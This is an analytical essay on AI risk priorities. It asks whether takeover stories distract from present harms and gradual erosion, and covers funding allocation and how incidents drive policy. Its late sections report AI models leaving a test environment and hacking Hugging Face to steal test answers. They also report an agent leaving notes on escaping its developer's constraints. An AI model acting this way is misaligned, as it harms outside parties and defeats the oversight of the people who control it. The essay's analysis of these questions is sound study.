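Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the concern about AI. A critic could reply that talk of existential risk helped cause the boom, because fear of unsafe AI helped persuade the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic to start those companies, which went on to raise billions. The critic would still have to show that the boom hurt work on present harms.

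Swoboda and colleagues see no need to explain technology executives' influence by talk of extinction, because tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. Wealth may well explain why legislators invite an executive to speak, but it does not explain what the executive then talks about. A critic needs to show only that talk of extinction added to the influence executives already had from their wealth.

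The evidence about companies is the weakest part of the reply. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in 2024 called biased and inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable". They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators. An apology for an embarrassing product is poor evidence of how Google lobbies. It would be better to compare what companies tell legislators about present and future harms.

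On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. A critic could reply that legislators had already spent months on the vetoed bill, and that Newsom signed a different law on frontier models a year later.

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the linking premise, because attention and resources "are not always zero-sum". They concede that discussing existential risk could cause some distraction. For example, someone worried about present harms might want developers to remove bias and toxic language from training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction. Overall, they judge the claims of distraction "largely unsupported".

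Their judgement is fair to the argument they reconstructed, but that argument requires more than it needs to. It fails if any one of the four effects is missing, even though a single effect could be enough to distract people. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

A simpler argument that focusing on extinction distracts from other AI problems does not depend on the four effects. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many dangers, and people take cues from one another about what to notice. They conclude that making extinction a global priority would take attention from privacy, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on workers. They also warn that rules designed for superintelligence may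 work badly for other problems. Limits on the open release of models might help contain a rogue AI, but could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

But an extra newspaper article about takeover could replace one about a celebrity's divorce instead of one about biased hiring.

### Grunewald's check of the evidence from 2023

In 2023, Grunewald, who works in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the existential-risk side, looked for signs of distraction after that spring's burst of publicity. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on this check, as does Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), so the two works do not provide independent evidence on this point.

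President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. At the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald considered the summit weak evidence that existential risk was crowding out other concerns, because international meetings have good reason to concentrate on global dangers. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

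Grunewald tracked Google searches for topics, campaigners and organisations associated with present harms, and most held steady or rose. Grunewald also estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in each of them, after adjusting for interest in AI generally. Most of the estimates were too close to zero to show an effect. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. But searches for copyright were still 1.3 standard deviations higher after the publicity than before it. Interest in copyright may therefore have grown quickly, but less than it would have without the interest in existential risk.

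Critics of AI companies also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and the follower counts of some, including Emily Bender, jumped. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. Ford also renewed its support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, at a higher yearly rate.

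None of these indicators shows what would have happened without the publicity. GPT-4 came out in the same weeks and could have raised interest in every kind of AI risk. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of the August awards may reflect earlier decisions. Follower counts are also a doubtful measure, because journalists looking for a reply to the extinction statement would call its critics, who could gain followers without anyone doing more about biased software. Grunewald's data make a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms very unlikely, but they don't rule out a modest loss, or one that took longer than a few months to appear.

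### Complements and substitutes

Häggström explains how the effect could go either way by imagining two neighbouring fields, A and B, that make up a larger field, C. If C has a fixed amount of money and attention, B loses whatever A gains. But publicity for A may persuade people that all of C matters and so attract new resources, and enough of these may reach B to leave it better off.

The growth that B needs is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that without takeover stories the total would be *T* and present harms would receive a share *s*, while with the stories the total is *T′* and the share is *s′*. Present harms gain if:

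*s′T′ > sT*, which is the same as *T′/T > s/s′*

If the stories cut the share from 40% to 30%, the total must be more than a third larger than it would otherwise have been.

Economists call two goods complements if having more of one makes people want more of the other, and substitutes if it makes them want less. Scott Alexander, a blogger who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, applied this idea to worries in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* (2021). Complaints about police brutality and faked evidence strengthen each other, so nobody tells campaigners to drop one for the other. Worries about unrelated subjects, such as obstruction in Congress and new variants of COVID, hardly affect each other. Alexander saw no good reason to think that worries about near-term and long-term AI risks were a rare pair that compete.

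Alexander made an exception for money that a funder has already set aside for one field. A disability charity, for instance, may have to choose between research on cures and support for disabled people. Alexander did not think the exception applied to AI, because donors to long-term AI safety would otherwise have funded work on pandemics or nuclear war, not on biased algorithms.

A donor who wants to prevent existential catastrophe could easily move money from work on sudden takeover to work on gradual erosion, since both serve that goal. Work on takeover is therefore more likely to compete for this donor's money with work on gradual erosion than with work on present harms.

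Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, also argued that concerns about AI reinforce one another. He was discussing survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which headlines about existential risk did not reduce people's concern about immediate harms. He argued that learning a new reason to fear a technology seldom makes its other dangers look smaller, and that most measures against one AI risk are neutral or helpful for the others.

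Mowshowitz admits several exceptions. Political attention can be scarce, limited resources force a choice, and some quick fixes work on current systems but would fail on stronger ones. When campaigners list several concerns, opponents may attack the weakest and ignore the others. Mowshowitz sees a more serious conflict among the catastrophic risks. People who prioritize preventing concentrated power above everything else tend to propose remedies that make misaligned AI, and often gradual disempowerment, more likely. For example, spreading powerful AI widely might hinder a would-be dictator but intensify the competition that pushes firms and governments to replace people.

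### Shared tools and coalitions

Concern about one AI risk can help reduce another if it leads to a rule that addresses both. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* recommends three such rules: legal liability for harm, closer regulation of how companies develop AI, and human power to override automated decisions. The Center, which published the extinction statement, took the first two from the AI Now Institute, which is best known for its work on present harms. The power to override could let an official reverse a biased decision about welfare payments and let an engineer stop a dangerous AI agent.

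Liability for small harms can also help prevent large ones. No company could pay for a catastrophe after causing it, so Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* recommends making developers pay for that risk earlier, when their systems cause smaller, related harms. Victims would get compensation, and developers would have a reason to prevent disasters too large for any insurer to cover. Similarly, a law that gives outside auditors access to a model helps both those testing for discrimination and those testing for sabotage, and a duty to report incidents could cover chatbot fraud as well as AI agents that break into other companies' computers.

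Researchers have made little use of this common ground. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model, with human checks, to classify 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics. They found that 95.4% did not engage in any depth with the other field, and only 59 combined the two fields' problems. Those 59 comprised 38 safety papers, 13 of which discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reports, and 21 ethics papers, only one of which did. These figures weaken Alexander's comparison with the police, since the same campaigners often oppose both brutality and faked evidence. They do not show that the fields compete for money, which the study did not cover.

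Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who used to make the distraction argument, has publicly called it wrong. He says the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's work, despite their reluctance to cooperate. Campaigners have cooperated more. In March 2026, conservatives, progressives, unions and faith groups endorsed 34 principles on themes including human control, concentrated power and human agency, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). That September, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund joined Common Cause, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen in asking Senate leaders for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits.

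In November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued five AI companies to stop them from developing new models. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the plaintiffs cited both actual cyberattacks and the companies' own warnings that AI might destroy humanity.

It is hard to tell whether such alliances increase the total effort or redirect it. The September letter made standards for advanced AI a minimum demand but listed protections for children who use chatbots among other measures worth considering. Public Citizen's lawyers, who have limited hours, may have added catastrophic risk to their usual consumer work or dropped some of that work to make room for the lawsuit.

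### Where reinforcement should fail

Concerns about AI should stop reinforcing one another when they compete for a fixed amount of money, staff or time. If a regulator has ten technical staff and assigns seven to test models for sabotage, only three remain to investigate biased lending. Public worry about AI in general may persuade legislators to pay for more staff next year, but the regulator still has only ten this year. A committee chair planning a two-hour hearing or a foundation with a fixed AI budget faces the same choice. Even a shared audit law only gives auditors access, and they still have to decide what to test.

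Remedies can also conflict when money is plentiful. *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers, warns that spreading AI development among more organisations may make rules harder to enforce. Even with a larger budget, a government could still have to choose between less concentrated power and easier enforcement.

Most of this literature compares extinction with present harms and contains little about gradual erosion. Swoboda and colleagues define existential risk primarily as extinction, and none of Grunewald's search topics concerned a gradual loss of human influence. Some shared tools would probably help with gradual erosion, since a rule that keeps officials in charge of decisions would also slow their replacement. Liability would help less, because a worker who loses a job to a cheaper machine usually has no legal claim. An audit of a single model would not detect gradual erosion. Gyevnár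 and Kasirzadeh suggest studying current bias and future loss of control together, as forms of unequal power and lost human agency. Such a framework could include gradual erosion, but they leave building it to future research.

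## The view that takeover deserves the largest share

A foundation or government choosing between risks may have good reasons to put takeover first. Takeover might do more damage than gradual erosion, come sooner, or be easier to prevent with the money available. Gradual erosion would then merit a small share of the budget, regardless of any influence from stories about rogue machines.

### Only one attempt

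Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make the most uncompromising case for this priority. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). *Resources for Introduction*, their online supplement to the book, treats predicting what AI will be able to do in a few years as a "hard call" and predicting who would control a world with superhuman AI as an "easy call".

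When a bridge collapses, engineers usually find out why and build the next one differently. If a superhuman AI system escaped control and killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the design. Its makers would therefore have to keep control of the first system capable of doing this, after testing their methods only on weaker ones. Gradual erosion seems easier to correct, at least in its early stages. For example, a government that automates its tax office too quickly can rehire the staff.

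A Lawfare review of the book objects that its thesis depends on questions the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The one-attempt argument does not settle them either. It shows that a failure would be permanent, which is a reason to prepare early, but it does not show that failure is likely. Kulveit and colleagues believe gradual disempowerment would be permanent too, so takeover differs in how little warning people might get.

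Takeover could also make slower risks irrelevant. If AI systems seize power in 2030, work to protect voters' influence in 2045 will have achieved nothing. The strength of this argument depends on how likely takeover is. Let *t* be the probability of takeover and *e* the probability of permanent disempowerment through gradual erosion if no takeover comes first. The chance of avoiding both is:

(1 − *t*) × (1 − *e*)

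Lowering *t* by one percentage point raises that chance by (1 − *e*) points, and lowering *e* by one point raises it by (1 − *t*) points. For someone who puts takeover at 95% and erosion at 50%, lowering the takeover risk by a point raises the chance ten times as much as lowering the erosion risk by a point (0.5 points against 0.05). For someone who puts them at 10% and 20%, lowering the takeover risk raises it slightly less (0.8 against 0.9). The argument is therefore strong only for people who already think takeover very likely. The same reasoning also applies to erosion, since preventing a takeover achieves less if the survivors will lose their influence anyway.

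### Whether aligned AI would prevent erosion

Tom Davidson, who also studies how people might use AI to stage coups, makes a more detailed case against prioritising gradual erosion. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), admittedly rough notes published on the forum LessWrong, he accepts that AI could end most people's wages. But he argues that somebody would still own the companies, and superhuman AI could invest the owners' money for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving the systems little to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%. Davidson expects extreme inequality because few people own much capital, but he does not see how humanity as a whole would lose control.

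Davidson makes a similar argument about the state. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If researchers had solved alignment, those people would have truthful, superintelligent advisers who could warn them if they were about to lose power. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. His argument therefore supports spending to prevent human coups as well as AI takeover.

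Kulveit and colleagues dispute the assumption that aligned AI would serve individual people. In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's co-authors predicted that institutions would align AI systems with their own interests, and argued that the person nominally in charge of a state or large company often serves the institution more than they control it. If the US government handed most of its work to AI systems that served the government as a whole, officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which citizens and much of the state would resist.

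The co-author compared future owners and officials to the British monarch. The tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Early kings could help decide what these bodies collected and could spend the proceeds, but the present king can do neither. Another commenter replied that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British monarchs gave up power with those examples in mind. The history does support the co-author's point that a title can outlast the power it once carried. But it is poor evidence that rulers would fail to notice the loss, and the violence makes it look more like a series of takeovers.

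The co-authors had a better answer on ownership, which is that property rights depend on a state to enforce them. A pensioner who loses his pension may starve because, unlike a worker who loses her savings, he can't go on earning. After full automation, everyone would be in the pensioner's position and would depend more heavily on a state that no longer needed them.

They also disagree about culture. Davidson expects people to control culture as long as they have most of the money, because producers will make what they want to buy. The co-author answered that culture shapes what people want, and gave the example of anonymous social media accounts that influence Elon Musk although he is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud makes the related point that people who make online videos know that clickbait wastes their viewers'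 time, but they lose views if they make something better. Giving each of them an aligned AI would not change what the market rewards.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as misalignment. A company might know how to build an honest assistant but sell a flattering one because customers prefer it. Davidson would tend to call the flattering assistant misaligned, while Kulveit and colleagues would blame the competition that made honesty unprofitable. For a donor, the label matters less than the remedy, and more research on making AI honest would achieve little here because the company already knows how.

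Davidson tested his view by writing the strongest opposing case he could. In his scenario, about twenty developers and hundreds of smaller firms compete to sell AI systems that do not seek power but do not fully serve their users either. People who use these systems get ahead of people who refuse, and adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing. Eventually the systems spend more than 99% of the value they produce on their own ends and return the rest to their users. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AIs doing research at over 100 times human speed would either fix the problem or, if they were badly misaligned, sabotage the attempt. Sabotage would bring back the risk of takeover.

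### Whether work on erosion can wait

Someone who considers gradual erosion likely might still think donors should fund work on takeover now and work on erosion later. Davidson argues that by the time a takeover or AI-enabled coup is apparent, it may be too late to respond, and powerful AI systems or people will be working to defeat any response. Erosion would unfold more slowly. Once it had begun, people would understand it better and could use advanced AI to help deal with it.

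This plan depends on people still being able to act once they understand the problem, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Duvenaud adds that people who live on a basic income might have to campaign constantly for a larger one. Governments would also see them as a source of instability and have a reason to weaken them further. If he is right, a donor who waits for clear evidence will fund a response when citizens have less power to carry it out.

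Waiting could also make a takeover easier. If Duvenaud is right that a coup would probably follow a period of erosion, slowing the erosion would help with both risks. In the comments on Davidson's notes, a reader wrote that if people remained economically indispensable, even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic. One of the paper's co-authors agreed, and pointed out that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. Being indispensable might protect people from an AI that still relied on human workers to run mines and power stations, but not from one that could build its own machines, like the AI in Yudkowsky's early story.

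### Resistance and backlash

In his August 2026 critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, also considers whether people would fight back. He finds that every feedback loop in the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues makes the danger worse. For example, companies that profit from automation lobby for weaker rules and then automate more. Real societies also have loops that slow change, as when layoffs provoke strikes that lead to limits on automation. Jedlička complains that both scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition".

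Jedlička offers several reasons to expect opposition to AI. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for limits on AI, and protesters held hunger strikes against its development. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may organise better than the machine-breakers did. He imagines politics splitting between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, and radicals who have lost work or autonomy to it. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's labour protections might soften the shock of job losses, for instance, while the Chinese Communist Party could control how companies deploy AI.

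People may react to the prospect of vastly more capable AI before it arrives, so warning of an outcome could prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of such AI becomes strong enough to redirect or even stop its development.

The critique identifies a real gap, but its examples show only that people resist, not that they succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt, although Jedlička thinks they treat it as a side issue, and they expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it. The Hollywood strike had leverage because studios still needed writers. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, which makes Davidson's advice to wait look riskier.

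The same objection applies to takeover scenarios, though more to the years before a takeover than to the takeover itself. Jedlička says that many accounts of existential risk ignore how people will interpret AI, and he credits *AI 2027* with including conflict between the United States and China. A mass movement can do little during a takeover that lasts only weeks, but in the years beforehand, public fear could produce a treaty that stops the most dangerous research, or persuade governments to race for fear of what a rival might build. *Lawfare* asks what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI, which points to much the same gap in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. They can reply that their forecast is conditional, since they say what will happen if someone builds it and campaign to make sure that nobody does.

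The objection applies more strongly to Christiano's account, in which AI systems gain influence for years and then stop cooperating, because people would have time to react to smaller failures along the way. It applies even more strongly to gradual erosion, since opposition would have to fail for longer and in more countries. Jedlička's critique is thus a reason to lower one's estimates of both risks, especially erosion. But it also suggests that if organised workers and voters can halt erosion, donors might achieve a great deal by funding their efforts to organise.

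### Dividing a budget

These arguments bear on how much good an extra dollar would do against each risk:

Value of an extra dollar = reduction in probability × size of the loss

The total probability of a catastrophe matters in this formula only through its effect on how much a dollar can reduce that probability. In an invented example, gradual erosion has a 20% chance of causing a permanent catastrophe, takeover has a 10% chance, and either would cause a loss of one million units. Once each field has received $100 million, another $1 million lowers the probability of a catastrophe from takeover by 0.005 percentage points but from erosion by only 0.001, because a laboratory can test a model for deception more easily than anyone can change the incentives of a whole economy. The next $1 million should therefore go to takeover, where it is worth 50 units rather than 10, even though erosion is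 twice as likely to cause a catastrophe.

Now suppose the fields have received different amounts of funding. The first researchers in a field can take the most promising projects, so assume that the benefit of another $1 million halves whenever the field's total funding doubles.

| How the money is divided | Value of the next $1m on takeover | Value of the next $1m on erosion |
|---|---|---|
| $100m each | 50 | 10 |
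| $400m on takeover, $20m on erosion | 12.5 | 50 |
| $350m on takeover, $70m on erosion | 14.3 | 14.3 |

With $400 million going to takeover and $20 million to erosion, the result reverses because erosion has so much less funding, and the next $1 million does four times as much good there. A donor who controlled the whole $420 million should move $50 million from takeover to erosion, which would equalize the returns. Takeover would still receive five-sixths of the money. Someone can therefore believe both that takeover deserves the largest share and that gradual erosion gets much less than it deserves.

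The result depends on inputs that the two sides dispute, such as the probability of erosion. Davidson's tenfold gap applies to worlds where alignment is solved, but suppose a donor puts erosion at 1% instead of 20% and assumes the same work still removes the same fraction of the risk. The best division of the $420 million then gives erosion about $4 million, so $20 million is already too much. Kulveit and colleagues would reject the 1% because they doubt that solving alignment would prevent erosion.

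Researchers also disagree about how bad the loss would be. Davidson thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a very good outcome, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Kulveit and colleagues count a lasting loss of human influence as a catastrophe and warn that it could end in extinction. A donor also has to decide how bad it would be if a small elite kept control while everyone else lost it, which may be the most likely result of erosion on Davidson's account.

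The dispute about waiting concerns when a dollar buys the most protection. If people will understand erosion much better in ten years, a donor might save the money until then. But if people are losing the power to respond, the same dollar will buy less protection each year. Work on one risk may also reduce the other. Davidson expects aligned AI to prevent most erosion, which would make alignment research more valuable. Work on erosion would be more valuable if, as Duvenaud expects, erosion prepares the way for a coup.

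The hardest number to estimate is how much another $1 million would reduce the probability of erosion. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping it. A donor could conclude from this that money would achieve little, or that spending a few million dollars to look for a plan would be an unusually good bet.

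## The view that incidents and institutions set priorities

On another view of the dispute, governments and companies act when something goes wrong and somebody already has a workable response. Few officials set priorities by estimating what an extra dollar would achieve against each risk. Accounts of takeover or erosion would then influence priorities much less than the critics suppose. Gradual erosion would receive little attention because it causes no incidents and no regulator has the means to deal with it. Takeover stories would not have crowded it out, since it would receive just as little attention if nobody had written about rogue machines.

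### Problems, proposals and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the best-known theory of this kind in 1984, from a study of the US federal government. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that Kingdon described three separate streams rather than a sequence in which a politician notices a problem, civil servants work out the options and the politician picks the best one. Attention to problems rises and falls quickly. Proposals develop slowly among researchers, officials and lobbyists, who often have them ready before anyone notices a problem they would solve. Politics changes with elections and the national mood. Major policy change becomes likely only when all three streams meet in a "window of opportunity", and most windows close before anyone uses them.

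British privatisation is an example. A new government did not want to invest in nationalised industries, so it saw their need for money as a problem, and selling them was one solution. But telecoms were technically easier to privatise than railways, so the policy affected the two industries differently. Kingdon also thought that attention to a problem may last only if policymakers know that a solution exists. Attention to gradual erosion may therefore fade, since nobody has a plausible plan for stopping it.

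Thomas Birkland studied the disasters that can open a window for policy change. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and mainly affects one area or group (quoted in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021, *During Disaster*). Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland included the word "potential" because nobody can tell in advance which disasters will change the agenda.

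Birkland's best example in *After Disaster* (1997) is the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska, which he says ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results. Its effects were harder to see, and people had already taken sides on nuclear power. An event can also dominate the agenda without changing the law, as school shootings in the United States often do.

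### Tests, responsible parties and moments of failure

Officials can act on a risk more easily if inspectors have a test that shows what to look for and regulators have a responsible party to order, fine or sue. A failure that everyone can see also helps, because it gives legislators a reason to act this year instead of next.

Gradual erosion often has no clear threshold, broken rule or date. Statisticians can measure labour's share of income, but nobody knows what figure would show that people had lost their influence. A firm that replaces its accountants with software has broken no rule, and neither has a ministry that lets AI draft its regulations. If people can no longer steer their society in 2050, historians may not agree on which decade they lost that ability.

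| | Test | Responsible party | Moment of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent breaking into an outside system | Trials in a closed environment | The developer | The break-in |
| Wrongful arrest after a faulty facial-recognition match | Error rates | The police and their supplier | The arrest |
| Sudden takeover | Indirect, through trials for deception and sabotage | The developer | Too late to act on |
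| Gradual erosion | No agreed measure | No single party | None |

Sudden takeover also fits institutions badly. Nobody could hold an inquiry after a successful takeover, so officials have to work from smaller failures, such as an AI agent that breaks out of a test. To see such a failure as a small version of a takeover, they need some account of what a full takeover would be like. Wrongful arrests, by contrast, meet all three conditions, so they should rank well above takeover if administrative fit alone set priorities. Critics such as Gebru and Bender complain that present harms do not get such priority. If they are right, fit is only part of the explanation.

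Slow problems can also attract attention through statistics. DeLeo and colleagues describe how cases of avian influenza accumulated over several years, which gave US policymakers time to revise their emergency organisation and the liability laws for vaccines. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people paid particular attention to milestones such as 100,000 deaths. A government worried about gradual erosion could create a similar milestone, for example by promising a public inquiry if labour's share of income fell from about 60% to below 50%. This threshold would be arbitrary, as the 100,000 milestone was. Measurement is a harder problem, because no agency has the job of measuring human influence, whereas health agencies already count infections.

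### From *AI 2027* to the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement between President Trump and six technology companies, came on 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked another company. The scenario *AI 2027* had come out almost eighteen months before the accord, in April 2025, and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about a year before it, in September 2025. The timing suggests that the incident mattered more than either publication.

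Other incidents changed little, and Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (August 2026) lists several. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its coding tool to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful cyberattacks. The report made front pages, but Congress responded with a single hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had got out of a test environment and posted on public websites without being told to. The disclosure appeared deep in a 244-page document and attracted little notice.

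On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. On 21 July, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. During an internal test of their hacking ability, the models had left their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers to steal the test answers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "significant security incident", and a spokesperson quoted in Fortune (2026) said it marked "an important moment for AI safety".

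OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records, and it found three cases of its models entering outside systems. It later reported a fourth, and Meta disclosed an incident too. On 3 August, the leaders of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked Altman for a briefing because they doubted that OpenAI secured and monitored its tests rigorously. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its data on the attack. They objected that OpenAI had released an experimental system without "reasonable controls or oversight". Both groups of officials were concerned with OpenAI's conduct, and their reasons did not depend on a theory of superintelligence.

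The accord's wording also reflects the incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of safeguards: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure their models do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways". Mascellino links that phrase to the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the accord Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures.

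The people who signed the accord gave various reasons. Trump called it "a form of protection" and praised the companies for policing themselves, but promised the same day never to stifle AI's growth. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology had "very real risks", and they describe the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. Nobody mentioned *AI 2027* or Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the remarks that they, Basu and Reuters reported from that day. But people do not always name what influenced them, and a politician has good reason to cite a recent attack instead of a work of fiction.

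Electoral politics also mattered. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that Republicans faced midterm elections on 3 November and a local backlash against data centres. In a poll that September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

The proposals predated the attack. OpenAI had already published a blueprint for federal rules that included third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised that blueprint in June. Rugaber and colleagues add that companies were already taking some of the accord's steps, or had promised to. The sequence fits Kingdon's theory well because the attack supplied the problem, the audit proposals were ready, and the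 election gave politicians a motive. But the theory is so flexible that it might also have fitted a different outcome, and Cairney and Zahariadis themselves ask whether researchers can make it more precise than a metaphor.

None of the accord's four layers deals with unemployment or dependence on AI. Yet Trump also said that the executives had agreed to support local schools or reduce energy costs in communities with data centres. Residents had won this promise without a disaster or a story about rogue machines. They could see the cost on their electricity bills, they knew which company was building, and they had an election coming. Voters can therefore win concessions on a slow problem if they can identify who is causing it. They cannot do so for gradual erosion as a whole, though they might for one employer's decision to automate.

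### One attack, several readings

People have to interpret an incident, so those who think stories matter can accept that the Hugging Face attack prompted officials to act and still argue that people learned what the attack meant from earlier accounts of AI.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* treats the attack as a security failure. It advises companies to isolate software that runs code and to monitor the credentials that let an intruder go further. In this account, the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, but the useful lessons were "older than the headline". A reader persuaded by this would give more money to security teams and might never think about superintelligence.

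Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column whose writer discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, treats the same attack as a loss of control. It argues that OpenAI does not fully control its models, and that a model that can get out of a test could eventually copy itself elsewhere on the internet. Reuters had reported that an OpenAI agent left notes explaining how later agents could free themselves from the company's constraints, though it could not establish a link between the notes and the attack. The column calls the notes a "red-alert moment for AI regulation". Readers who accept this argument would want limits on the models themselves.

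The facts support parts of both readings. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that OpenAI had removed the models' guardrails for the test, and that nobody told them to attack another company. OpenAI also took several days to notice. Better isolation might have prevented the break-in, as the security reading implies, but the lack of it does not explain why the models attempted one. But the models were seeking the answers to a test, not power. A system waiting for the right moment to strike, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, would have had strong reason to avoid such a conspicuous theft.

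News reports mixed the two vocabularies. Fatimah (2026) quoted Altman's milder phrase about a security incident under the headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, cited experts who called the attack a wake-up call and warned of more worrying behaviour to come.

The fifteen attorneys general blamed negligence. Some users of the social network Bluesky called the attack a marketing stunt, which is hard to believe given that law enforcement was brought in. Nvidia formed an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to promote open AI tools for defence, because Hugging Face had been unable to use the leading American models against the attackers and had turned to Chinese ones. People thus used the same attack to argue for tighter security, legal action, limits on AI models and freer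 access to them.

DeLeo and colleagues write that the way people frame an event defines the problem and so narrows the range of policy solutions. If those responsible can present a disaster as unforeseeable, they can also shift the blame from human error to chance. OpenAI called the attack unprecedented. But according to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the accord that the company's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months earlier, which favours the attorneys general's reading.

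The accord reflects more than one reading. Its auditors and board committees are ordinary remedies for a badly run company. But it also requires companies to monitor the "alignment" of their models, a term that the attack alone would not have suggested and that comes from a field that owes much to fear of takeover. Takeover stories may therefore have influenced which measures were available to officials more than when officials acted.

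### Separating the effect of stories from that of events

One way to separate the two is to compare incidents that did different amounts of damage. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. Digital Spirits considers this a bigger warning than any earlier incident, but it drew far less attention in Washington than the Hugging Face attack. If damage determined priorities, the Mexican breaches should have drawn more attention.

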